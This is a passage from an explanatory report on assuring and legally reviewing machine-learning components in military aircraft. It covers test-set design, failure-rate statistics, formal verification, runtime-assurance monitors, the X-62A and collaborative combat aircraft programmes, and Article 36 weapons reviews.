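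The developer prepares three separate test sets. The generalisation set contains new images from the intended conditions and measures ordinary performance. The robustness set contains difficult images, for example with unusual clouds or with the boom in front of the receiver. Under the requirements, the component must be robust even when the boom hides the receiver entirely. A tester would need to know the right answer in that case, since a single image would show no receiver to find. The third set measures uncertainty. If the network gives 1,000 boxes a confidence of 0.9, about 900 of them should be correct. If only 700 are, anyone who relies on the score will trust it too much.

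Flight-test videos do not cover all the conditions, so the developer adds synthetic images from a simulator with three-dimensional models of the aircraft, and also runs test scenarios in the simulator. This saves money but is risky. If the simulator renders desert glare incorrectly, the same error appears in training and testing, and a network that has learned the wrong glare will pass. Only real images in the test sets protect against this, and an authority could demand a minimum share of them in every condition.

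With video, the rule that each image may belong to only one set does not prevent a developer from putting one frame into training and the next, almost identical frame into a test. EASA's concept paper calls for independence between the sets but allows some overlap for components of low criticality, an allowance a developer might request at level D. Keeping all the frames from one flight in the same set would take little effort and would give a more accurate score.

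De Cacqueray and colleagues conclude that the W-shaped process works for the refuelling case, but that secrecy can undermine it. If the customer cannot share all the details of its operations, the developer describes the operating conditions incompletely or wrongly, and the mistake passes into the operational design domain, the robustness requirements and finally the datasets. The network may then fail on its first mission even though all the documents are consistent with one another. Secrecy also reduces the supply of real images, which makes errors in the synthetic ones harder to notice.

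They propose that the customer take part in the training. A military airworthiness authority might go further than a civil one could, because its staff can hold security clearances. It could compare the domain with the real war plans, or keep a test set secret from the developer. Either would help if the planners know where the force will fight.

### How many hours without a failure?

Section 2's figure of three million failure-free hours for a rate of one in a million comes from a short calculation. Suppose that testers run n independent trials and see no failure. If the true probability of failure in each trial is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

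(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If each flight hour counts as one trial, 3,000 hours without a failure support a failure rate of no more than 1 in 1,000 per hour. If the rate were any higher, the chance of a clean record over those hours would be less than one in twenty. The table shows how many failure-free hours stricter targets would require, and how long twenty aircraft would take to fly them at 300 hours each per year.

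| Target failure rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for twenty aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3,000,000,000 | 500,000 years |

Civil guidance for large aeroplanes uses the last figure for failures that could be catastrophic. A single failure during testing raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need about 474,000 hours instead of 300,000 to support the middle target.

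Ten thousand copies of a simulator, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would simulate three billion hours in about four months, but the bound would apply only to the failure rate in the simulator.

The measured error rate also depends on what testers count as a trial. A camera that records 25 images a second produces 3,000 images in two minutes, but if they all show the same aircraft, clouds and light, they are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Finding the receiver in every image would therefore not justify claiming an error rate below 1 in 1,000. For refuelling, a whole approach is a more sensible unit. Missing the aircraft in one image may not be a failure if the system finds it again in the next, so the authority has to define failure for the system before anyone counts failures.

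Combat violates the formula's assumptions, though peacetime flying may roughly satisfy them. The most important assumption is that the system is tested in the same mix of conditions in which it will be used. If 300,000 failure-free hours include only 30 hours in which somebody jams the aircraft's sensors, the bound for jammed flight is 3/30, or one failure in ten hours. If half of all wartime flying takes place under jamming, the bound on the overall failure rate is about one failure in twenty hours, which is 5,000 times worse than the 1 in 100,000 calculated from all the test hours together.

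The assumption that failures are independent does not hold in combat either. An enemy who finds a manoeuvre or a decoy that confuses the network will use it again, and every aircraft with the same weights has the same weakness. In civil flying, by contrast, one aircraft's trouble with an unusual cloud does not make the next aircraft more likely to meet one. The formula also assumes that the component stays the same, so the count of flight hours restarts at zero for a new model unless somebody can show that the old hours still apply.

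A few thousand hours of varied testing can show that a component does not fail often under the test conditions, which may be enough for level D or a restricted trial. That much testing cannot support the failure rates a civil regulator expects for a flight control system, so an authority that reads a claim of one failure in a billion hours should ask what evidence besides testing supports it.

### Proving what a network will do

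Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a network meets a requirement for every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody tested.

For example, a very small network might have one input x, between 0 and 2, and two units, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 1). Its output is y = a − b, and the requirement is that y never exceed 1.5. A quick method bounds each unit separately. Since a is at most 2 and b is at least 0, it shows only that y is at most 2, which is not enough to prove the requirement. This bound is loose because it ignores the fact that a and b depend on the same x. When x is below 1, b is zero and y = x, so y is less than 1. When x is 1 or more, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many possible inputs, so y never exceeds 1 and the network meets the requirement.

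Each unit can double the number of cases, as in coverage testing. Practical tools avoid most of these cases because many units never switch within a small range of inputs.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017) applied such a tool to networks with 300 units each. The networks were an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that advises a gentle or sharp turn to the left or right, or reports that no conflict exists. The original system looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Researchers had trained 45 networks to imitate the table in less than three megabytes. Each network took five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

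One requirement was that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues proved that all 42 networks they checked against this requirement met it. For a different requirement, their tool found an input that made a network give the wrong advice. Both results are useful to an authority, because a proof covers every input in the specified range and a counterexample gives engineers a specific failure to investigate. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general verification problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

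The tools can now answer in seconds or minutes many questions about ACAS Xu that once took hours. Researchers compare them in a yearly competition, and the 2025 round had eight teams and included image classifiers much larger than the ACAS Xu networks. For those classifiers, the tools usually check whether small changes to a particular image can change the answer. If each pixel of a 100 by 100 image can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, there are about 10 to the power of 4,771 versions of the image, and a single proof can cover all of them.

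That protects against sensor noise and some very subtle attacks. It does not cover a tank seen from another side, because nearly every pixel then changes by much more than one shade. The main obstacle for the recogniser is that nobody can specify, in terms of pixels, which images show a tank, so a tool cannot prove that the recogniser identifies tanks correctly.

The manoeuvring component is better suited to proof in this respect, because its inputs are physical quantities. Section 2's low-flight rule requires the software to command the nose up when the aircraft is below 200 metres and descending faster than 10 metres a second. The rule specifies a range of inputs and a condition on the output, so engineers could try to prove that the trained network obeys it. A proof would recover part of what DO-178C gets from low-level requirements, but only for rules that somebody thinks to write. The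 ACAS Xu researchers also had a table to judge the networks against, and air combat has no equivalent.

A proof about the trained model may not hold for the model on the aircraft. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave differently depending on how a computer rounds numbers and the order in which it adds them. Such networks could mislead every verification tool they tested. They designed the networks to do this, and an honest developer's model is unlikely to behave so badly by accident. Still, in the second V, an authority should demand a proof that accounts for the flight computer's arithmetic.

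Regulators have not yet decided how much to rely on such proofs. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that evaluated current verification and validation methods, still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, define the operational design domain of a collision-avoidance network and note that regulators do not yet give guidelines on which tools and methods to use. A developer who offers a proof today has to persuade the authority in each case that the tool is sound and the requirement is the right one.

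Even if engineers prove that a neural network always commands the nose up below 200 metres, the aircraft may still hit the ground because it is too heavy or too fast to recover. To rule that out, they have to combine the network with equations for the aircraft's motion and calculate every state the two can reach together. This is much harder than checking the network alone, and the result is only as accurate as the equations. It is often easier to verify a small, separate monitor that takes control before the aircraft gets too low, an arrangement called runtime assurance.

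## How can learned software fly before it is certified?

Runtime assurance lets an unverified controller fly an aircraft with acceptable risk, because a small, verified program checks the controller's commands and can take over. In a 2022 advisory, the US Air Force told programme offices that they might need a special architecture for neural networks, and runtime assurance is one form of it. Engineers can verify the checking program with DO-178C, because its behaviour comes from written rules. The standards body ASTM International has published F3269, a practice for designing such systems, and an authority could add it to a certification basis.

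### How the monitor works

Sensors measure the aircraft's state x, which includes its height, speed and attitude. The unverified controller, here the manoeuvring component, proposes a command. A monitor then uses equations of motion to predict x⁺, the state that the command would produce by the next check, and calculates whether a simple backup controller could still keep the aircraft safe from that state. If it could, the command goes to the flight controls; otherwise, the backup flies the aircraft until the danger has passed. The cycle repeats throughout the flight.

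Engineers define "safe" as a set S of permitted states, for example all those with a height of at least 150 metres. Checking that the aircraft is inside S is not enough. An aircraft 200 metres up and diving at 100 metres a second is still inside S but will soon hit the ground. The monitor therefore has to check the whole recovery:

φ(t; x⁺) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0

Here φ(t; x⁺) is the aircraft's state t seconds after the backup takes over at x⁺. The path to x⁺ must also stay inside S. If the backup could save the aircraft at the first check, it could also do so at every later check, because the monitor allows only commands that lead to states from which the backup could save it. The aircraft therefore stays inside S whatever the network proposes, provided that the monitor's predictions are accurate and the backup works.

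For the 150-metre limit, suppose that the backup is a pull-up. It takes half a second to have any effect and then accelerates the aircraft upwards at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity. An aircraft at height h, descending at v metres a second, loses 0.5v metres during the delay and v²/40 metres during the pull-up, so the condition becomes:

h − 0.5v − v²/40 ≥ 150

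The monitor checks every half second. At one check, the aircraft is at 300 metres and descending at 60 metres a second. The table shows what happens to two possible commands.

| Proposed command | Predicted state at next check | Height lost in recovery | Lowest point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease the descent to 40 m/s | 275 m, descending at 40 m/s | 60 m | 215 m | Allowed |
| Steepen the descent to 80 m/s | 265 m, descending at 80 m/s | 200 m | 65 m | Backup takes over |

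In the second case the backup starts from 300 metres, loses 120 metres and levels out at 180 metres, safely above the limit. Section 2's rule, which commands the nose up below 200 metres, would not have been enough, because at 60 metres a second a pull-up that begins at 200 metres ends at 80 metres.

The idea is older than learned controllers. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The pilot, who may have lost consciousness in a hard turn, is the unverified controller here. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) places the system at 2014 on a timeline of autonomy in aviation. Auto GCAS waits until almost the last moment to act because pilots who fly low on purpose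 would not tolerate frequent interruptions.

Javorsek, an Air Force colonel who then directed the F-35's US operational test team, also proposed a flowchart for deciding whether a system is fit for flight testing. Engineers first ask whether they can use physics to predict all its outputs, apart from ordinary random scatter. If not, they ask whether they can bound the outputs "with physical certainty". If they can, the system may fly, and they calculate the risk from the bounds. Otherwise, they must redesign the system or the test. A neural network on its own would probably fail these checks, but one with a reliable monitor checking its outputs could pass.

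### The X-62A tests

The best-known trial of learned controllers used the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. The aircraft belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California, which has long used it to test experimental flight controls. In late 2022, the Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) installed machine learning models in it, according to the aviation news service The Air Current.

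The models, or "agents", came from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme and were trained largely by reinforcement learning in simulators. In an earlier contest between eight contractor teams, the winning agent beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0 in simulated dogfights. Javorsek attributes the victory to better aiming and decision-making. However, a controller that would break a real aircraft can still perform well in a simulator.

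The X-62A has a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot on board. The system proved reliable in the late 1990s, and the team did not change it when they upgraded the aircraft's computers. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, who flew as a safety pilot, told The Air Current that the agents were "completely unproven robots" and that every test had been "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying.

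DARPA counted 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software between December 2022 and September 2023. Under ordinary rules, engineers would have had to verify each change before the next flight, so this pace would have been very hard to reach without the safety trips. The line count is a poor measure of how much the agents themselves changed, because most of a network's behaviour depends on its weights.

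The programme ended with a dogfight between the X-62A and a crewed F-16 in September 2023. DARPA said the safety pilots did not have to switch the agent off during the dogfights, but it did not say who won. The flights showed that a learned agent can fly hard manoeuvres near another aircraft and that a monitor can make such a test acceptably safe. They provide hardly any evidence about how often an agent fails. Even if all 21 flights had gone perfectly with unchanged software, Section 3's formula would give an upper bound of about one failure in seven flights, and the software did change, which weakens the bound further.

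Javorsek worried about the small scale of this testing before the flights began. He contrasted the single X-62A and its "very few" flight hours with the thousands of vehicles and hundreds of millions of miles that developers of self-driving cars had used. The gap has since narrowed somewhat. By September 2026, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, and DARPA was turning to combat beyond visual range.

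### Separating flight software from mission software

An uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot on board, so its designers need another way to stop experimental software from crashing it. One option is to separate the flight software from the mission software. The flight software is part of the aircraft and keeps it stable and within its limits. The mission software chooses tactics and sends the flight software instructions on where to go. If the flight software can reject dangerous instructions, an error in the mission software need not cause a crash, and engineers can replace the mission software without rewriting the flight controls.

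The US Air Force has adopted this division for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters. It awards separate contracts for the aircraft and the mission software. Of the two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance uses mission software from Collins Aerospace, part of RTX, and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury uses mission software from Shield AI. The mission software connects to the aircraft through a government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture. The Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents this standard as central to its acquisition reform. According to Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, the aircraft makers remain responsible for integrating both kinds of software.

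The U.S. Air Force's reasons for separating mission software from flight software are mainly commercial. Its briefing *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* lists avoiding dependence on one vendor as the first reason. In early tests, the Air Force paired each company's mission software with a different aircraft, so the tests did not show that one company's software could replace the other's. The separation makes it possible for the flight software to check instructions against a recovery condition like the one above, but the Air Force has not published whether the software does this.

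### The collaborative combat aircraft in 2026

The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. In February 2026 General Atomics announced that the aircraft had flown with the Collins mission software for more than four hours, while a person on the ground sent it commands. Shield AI's Hivemind software flew on the YFQ-44A soon afterwards. Shield AI (2026) calls Hivemind an "AI pilot" and reports "full mission autonomy", whereas the Air Force describes the flights of both aircraft as semi-autonomous.

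In early October, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A from the air for the first time. The pilot gave high-level tactical instructions, and the drone's software carried them out with what the Air Force called dynamic manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). In November, Hivemind enabled several of these aircraft to fly together and carry out tactics against other aircraft beyond visual range, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026).

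Both types have also fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target, in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) describes the YFQ-44A's shot in July and the YFQ-42A's in November. The Air Force stressed that people oversaw weapon release in the July test.

It is much less clear which parts of these aircraft are learned. In a 2025 release reprinted by ASDNews, General Atomics referred to "a learned AI autonomy core" but did not say which functions the core performs. Shield AI's description of an AI pilot is no more exact, so readers cannot tell whether a trained network chose the manoeuvres in the October and November flights or engineers had written most of the rules.

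The approvals are also hard to trace. Under the process in Section 2, a prototype in testing would normally fly on a temporary Military Flight Release, but the public announcements do not name the document, its limits or the official who signed it. These missing details will matter more as the fleet grows. The Air Force ordered both designs into production in June 2026 and wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade.

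### The crash of a YFQ-42A

A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. A safety review traced the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company changed the software, and after a joint review with the Air Force, unnamed "technical authorities" endorsed the changes. YFQ-42A flights had resumed by 21 May.

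Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, told Breaking Defense that the response justified the decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". In other words, the Air Force would rather lose a prototype than delay the programme or discover the fault in war. This reasoning is sound for a test with nobody nearby but would be weaker for a test over a town.

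The company's president told Aviation Week that the fault lay in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot. Neither he nor the Air Force has described that autopilot as learned. According to the published account, the crash was caused by the flight software, which a runtime monitor would normally depend on, rather than by experimental mission software.

A similar mistake could make the monitor in the worked example fail. If the aircraft is a quarter heavier than the monitor's equations assume, the same lift produces an upward acceleration of about 14 metres per second squared instead of 20. For a pull-up that starts at 300 metres with a descent of 60 metres a second, the monitor would predict a loss of 120 metres and a safe recovery, but the aircraft would lose 159 metres and drop to 141 metres, nine below the limit.

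### Emerald Flag, the MQ-28 and Centaur

At the start of December 2026, two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, explain that the FAA restricts where and when uncrewed aircraft can fly, even military ones, so the Air Force had to obtain clearances for the journey. Trevithick and Altman think crewed aircraft must have escorted the drones. An escort would have added a safeguard outside the drones' own software.

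The exercise is meant to show whether the drones can work within a larger force. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, whose unit is preparing them for service, said the things to learn include whether the radios and the "target" button work and whether pilots trust the aircraft. These tests are useful but will not reveal much about rare failures. The Air Force has promised only limited details afterwards.

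The MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed first for the Royal Australian Air Force, joined US and coalition aircraft in another large exercise, Valiant Shield 2026. An American experimental unit took part in its operations, although the aircraft is not officially in the US programme. Public accounts describe where the MQ-28 flew and with whom, but not what learned software it used, if any, or which authority cleared the aircraft and on what terms.

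Mobility Engineering's *Are Military Avionics Systems Ready for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, controlled the movements of a Saab Gripen E fighter during a series of test flights in 2025. A pilot was on board, and Saab had designed the Gripen E to keep flight-critical software separate from tactical software, so the flights combined two of the protections described above. The flights have received far more publicity than the terms on which a Swedish authority cleared them.

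### Does a monitor make certifying the network unnecessary?

If an aircraft stays inside its safe set whatever the network proposes, an authority might conclude that it need certify only the monitor and the backup. For a short trial over an empty range, this is nearly right. In service, the behaviour of the network still affects safety, because it determines how often the aircraft depends on the backup. If λ is the number of takeovers per flight hour and q is the chance that a takeover fails, the accident rate from this cause is:

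r = λ × q

If the network triggers a takeover once every ten hours and one takeover in 10,000 fails, there will be one accident every 100,000 hours. Meeting the civil target of one accident in a billion hours with the same backup would require the network to trigger a takeover no more than once every 100,000 hours. Showing that takeovers are that rare would require the kind of evidence that the monitor was supposed to replace.

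MIL-STD-882E leads to a similar conclusion. A monitor with time to intervene makes the manoeuvring component semi-autonomous instead of autonomous, but the component's criticality index stays at 1, so the programme must do the same analysis and testing as it would without the monitor. Redundant protection against every hazard could lower the index to 2, but the programme would still have to analyse the software's requirements, architecture and design. A monitor is a good reason to ask for less evidence about the network, but some is still needed.

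A monitor can also intervene when it should not. In the worked example it makes 7,200 checks an hour, so if it wrongly rejects one safe command in 10,000, it will interrupt the flight every 83 minutes on average. Adding a safety margin makes needless interventions more likely. If engineers add 50 metres for errors in measuring height, the backup must take over at 320 metres instead of 270 when the aircraft is descending at 60 metres a second, even if 270 would have been safe. A needless pull-up wastes a test in peacetime, but in combat it could lift the aircraft out from behind a hill and into view of an enemy radar. An enemy who had worked out the monitor's limits could deliberately provoke a pull-up.

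Some limits conflict with one another. If a crewed fighter is directly above the drone, a pull-up that avoids the ground may cause a collision, so the backup needs the fighter's position and a prediction of where its pilot will turn. A minimum height cannot apply during take-off and landing, so the monitor needs different rules for those phases. Other requirements are hard to express as limits. A wingman should not confuse the pilot it accompanies or leave that pilot exposed, but engineers cannot easily translate "confuse" or "exposed" into heights, speeds and distances. The authority still has to rely on evidence about the network itself for such behaviour.

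The monitor also does not check the choice of target. If the recogniser labels a civilian lorry as a military truck, the aircraft can approach it without breaking any flight limit. Engineers could have the monitor block weapon release outside an agreed area, but the lorry may be inside that area. To catch the mistake, the monitor would need its own reliable way to tell the two vehicles apart, and the engineers trained a network because they could not write rules for doing this.

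## What must a legal review decide about a learned component?

The legal reviewer has to decide whether a force may rely on a recogniser that sometimes mistakes a civilian lorry for a military truck.

Article 36 prescribes no method, but most published accounts put the questions in a similar order. According to Buchan, the reviewer first decides whether the duty to review applies. The reviewer then looks for a rule that prohibits or restricts this particular kind of weapon. If there is none, the reviewer applies the general rules that cover all weapons. Damian Copeland, a colonel who directs operations and international law in the Australian Defence Force, adds a last step in *A Functional Approach* (2024), published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy, West Point. In this step a state may apply limits of its own that go further than the law.

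American reviewers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or falls into a prohibited category. If it passes, they consider restrictions on its use, as US Army officers McKee and Colclough explain in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*.

Goussac and Liivoja argue in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that legal advice that the normal use of a capability would be unlawful should overrule any advice in favour of using it. No senior official can accept illegality in the way that an acquisition executive can accept a high airworthiness risk. If the use is lawful, or lawful under conditions, the decision-maker may still weigh tactics, policy and ethics. A state's determination is not binding internationally, according to the rapporteur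 of the committee that drafted Article 36, whom Dustin Lewis cites in a 2019 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog.

### Weapon, means or method

The duty applies to a new weapon, means or method of warfare, but Additional Protocol I defines none of these terms. (Retraining raises the separate problem of what makes a modified weapon "new".) Lawyers generally agree that a weapon is an instrument that can carry out an attack, and the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence".

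States that conduct reviews usually include weapon systems as well as weapons, so a reviewer has to decide where the system ends. Buchan would include any part integral to the weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland give the example of a targeting sensor installed as a critical component of a missile system, and say the missile's review must cover the sensor. Buchan regards Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system. Its software identifies an incoming projectile, predicts where it will land, determines whether to engage it and adjusts the interceptor's path in one continuous process.

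A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's capacity to attack. In practice, the reviewer has to find out how the equipment works and how the force will use it. A surveillance system needs a review if it collects and processes information used in targeting, according to *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute paper written after a seminar with officials from six countries. A method of warfare is a general way of using weapons or means, such as bombing from high altitude or attacking with swarms of drones. One pilot's tactics on a given day are too specific to count as a method.

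On these definitions, the category of a learned component depends on what the aircraft does with its output:

| Component | Use of its output | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| Target recogniser | Guides a missile | Part of a weapon system |
| Target recogniser | Appears on an operator's screen | Means of warfare |
| Manoeuvring component | Flies the aircraft to its patrol area | None |
| Manoeuvring component | Brings the aircraft into a firing position | Means of warfare, or part of a weapon system |
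| Navigation aid | Shows the aircraft's route | None |
| Navigation aid | Supplies the heading used to locate targets | Means of warfare |

Buchan says that software which military aircraft use for navigation is not a means of warfare, which is right when the software only helps the aircraft find its way. But if the aircraft's computer also uses the heading to calculate where a target is, the software is processing information used in targeting, so by Boulanin's criterion it needs a review. A one-degree error in the heading would move the calculated position of a target ten kilometres away by about 175 metres, and a missile sent to those coordinates could hit the next street.

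The manoeuvring component is harder to classify. It does not choose targets, but in air combat its purpose is to get the aircraft into a position from which it can attack. This directly affects the capacity to attack, so a reviewer should probably examine it. The examination could be fairly short. The reviewer would ask, for example, whether the component tends to put the aircraft in firing positions from which a missile that misses would fall on a town. Boulanin gives the related example of a loitering munition, which circles over an area before diving on a target and may crash among civilians if its automated flight control fails.

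For a real aircraft, the missile may be the easiest part to review. In a 2025 Lieber Institute paper on lethal autonomous weapon systems, *Diverging Standards in the Legal Review of LAWS*, Khachatryan notes that the AIM-120 missile, which Anduril's Fury aircraft can carry, has already had its own legal review. He thinks the aircraft needs a new one because its software could change how and when a force uses such missiles.

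### Software that only recommends targets

Some software suggests targets without controlling a weapon, and people decide whether to attack them. Israel used several such systems in the war with Hamas that began in 2023. According to the press reports Buchan relies on, Lavender combined data to mark suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones. Gospel did the same for buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracked people to their homes. For Lavender and Gospel, human analysts checked the suggestions and more senior intelligence officers made the final choice.

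Buchan concludes that all three are means of warfare, because they help people identify enemy forces and structures and so directly affect Israel's capacity to attack. In his view it makes no difference that people make the final decision. Israel is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so his conclusion about what Article 36 covers does not show that Israel breached a treaty duty.

An opponent could reply that almost everything in a headquarters informs targeting, including maps, translation software and weather forecasts. If informing a decision were enough to require a legal review, a ministry would have to review its office computers, and reviewers would have less time to review missiles. Analysts and officers are also involved, so a wrong suggestion does not kill anyone unless several people miss the mistake.

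Buchan's position survives this objection if the word "direct" limits what his definition covers. He excludes software that only maps terrain. Someone using a map must still work out what to attack, whereas Lavender recommends a particular person as a target. Human checks also protect less than they appear to. Boulanin describes automation bias, the tendency of operators to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. An officer who sees only a name and a score may have little to check them against.

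The United States draws the boundary more narrowly. Buchan notes that its policy requires reviews of "weapons or weapons systems" but not of means and methods of warfare in general. A 1979 US Army regulation was narrower still, limiting a weapon system to components with a direct injuring or damaging effect, which would probably exclude even a recogniser on board the aircraft. Khachatryan, by contrast, writes that every new American munition, sensor or platform since 1974 has had a legal review. The wording of the policy supports Buchan, though reviewers may well examine more than it requires. If American officials follow the wording strictly, the same recogniser could receive a weapons review when it guides a missile but not when it runs on a server at headquarters. Even then, a DoD acquisition directive that McKee and Colclough describe requires US information systems to comply with the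 law of armed conflict.

Goussac and Liivoja would avoid much of this argument. They recommend that states ask whether international law regulates any of a capability's functions and, if so, whether the capability can comply. Lavender would then need a review because the law regulates the choice of targets, whether the software is a weapon, a means of warfare or neither. Article 36 does not clearly require this approach, so a state would be adopting it as good practice.

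### Bans on the weapon itself

Once the duty applies, the reviewer checks whether the weapon is specifically banned. Treaties prohibit biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Copeland assumes that no rule of international law specifically prohibits or regulates autonomous weapons. On that assumption, a neural network does not by itself make a weapon unlawful. Some states, including Sweden and the United Kingdom, also consider how the law may develop, because a ministry would not want to buy an aircraft that a later treaty forbids it to use.

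The general rule against superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering protects combatants, and it usually concerns the munition, because a fragment causes the same injury whether a pilot or a network chose the target. Incendiary weapons are an exception because their lawfulness can depend on what they hit. Buchan reads the rule as barring incendiaries against personnel where they would cause unnecessary suffering, but not against equipment. A reviewer should therefore allow an autonomous incendiary weapon to attack only structures and vehicles with nobody in them. The recogniser would then have to determine whether a truck was empty, which is much harder than recognising a truck.

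A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if it strikes military objectives and civilians without distinction. Few learned components will fail this test, because a recogniser that can tell the two apart in some places is not indiscriminate by nature. Suppose the recogniser on the example aircraft correctly labels 95 per cent of military trucks but labels 2 per cent of civilian lorries as military. The table shows its results for 10,000 vehicles in each of two places.

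| | Military supply route | Public motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Military trucks | 9,000 | 100 |
| Civilian lorries | 1,000 | 9,900 |
| Military trucks labelled "military" | 8,550 | 95 |
| Civilian lorries labelled "military" | 20 | 198 |
| Share of "military" labels that are correct | 99.8% | 32% |

The network and its error rates are the same in both columns. Almost every "military" label is right on the supply route, but about two in three are wrong on the motorway, so an aircraft that attacked there on the label alone would hit more civilian lorries than military trucks. This is why Article 36 refers to use that would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances". The reviewer cannot approve the recogniser for attacks on the motorway without some further check on each target, even though the recogniser is not unlawful in itself.

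The force's plans determine which column matters. Reviewers examine the normal or expected use of a weapon, and the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol says that a state need not foresee every misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon. If the force intends to use the aircraft only over the supply route, the motorway is a misuse, and the reviewer could disregard it. But if the war plans include attacks on convoys wherever they travel, the motorway is part of the expected use, however the programme office described the aircraft.

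The case of enemy deception is less clear, but if the force can foresee the deception, it should count as part of the conditions of use. Buchan warns that somebody could alter a school bus so that a system takes it for a military transport vehicle. A programme office might say that this is the enemy's wrongdoing and not the weapon's normal use, but weapons are normally used against enemies who are trying to defeat them.

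The reviewer also checks the weapon against the other rules that bind the state. One prohibits weapons likely to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment, a risk that again depends mostly on the munition. Human rights law may be more relevant to the software. Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom see value in considering it because troops sometimes use military weapons for law enforcement, such as on peacekeeping missions. Buchan adds that if a system monitors whole populations, its reviewer must consider civilians' right to privacy, though lawyers dispute how far that right applies in war.

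They also disagree about the Martens Clause, which invokes "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" to protect people in cases that treaties do not cover. If the clause is an independent test, a reviewer could reject a weapon that selects human targets without a person deciding, even if it never makes a mistake. Human Rights Watch has argued that reviewers should recognise that many people find fully autonomous weapons unacceptable under the clause. Buchan sees the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules, and the US government told a 2015 meeting on autonomous weapons that it does not prohibit any particular weapon. On that reading, a reviewer could not reject a weapon because of public unease alone.

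### Who applies the rules to each attack?

Three further rules govern individual attacks rather than the weapon itself. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct their operations only against military objectives. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The rule on precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or minimise civilian harm. Much of this law is in Articles 51 and 57 of the Protocol, which *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) identifies as particularly relevant to autonomous weapons.

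Commanders normally apply these rules, because the answer depends on the facts at the time. Buchan's example is a soldier who hears movement in dense woodland and fires into it. The attack is probably indiscriminate if she has only heard a rustle, but probably not if she is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence reports of an attack planned from that wood. A review of the rifle could not distinguish these cases, because the rifle is the same in both.

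A traditional review therefore does not cover these rules. As Copeland describes it, the reviewer decides whether the weapon is lawful and capable of lawful use, and commanders and users are responsible for how they use it.

Copeland argues that this is not enough when software performs part of the targeting. Boulanin explains why by comparing an automated weapon with a rifle. The person holding a rifle determines whether its target is lawful, but when the weapon is automated, the user's compliance depends mainly on how well the system can follow the targeting rules. If nobody has tested that ability before the war, the commander has to trust that the system has it.
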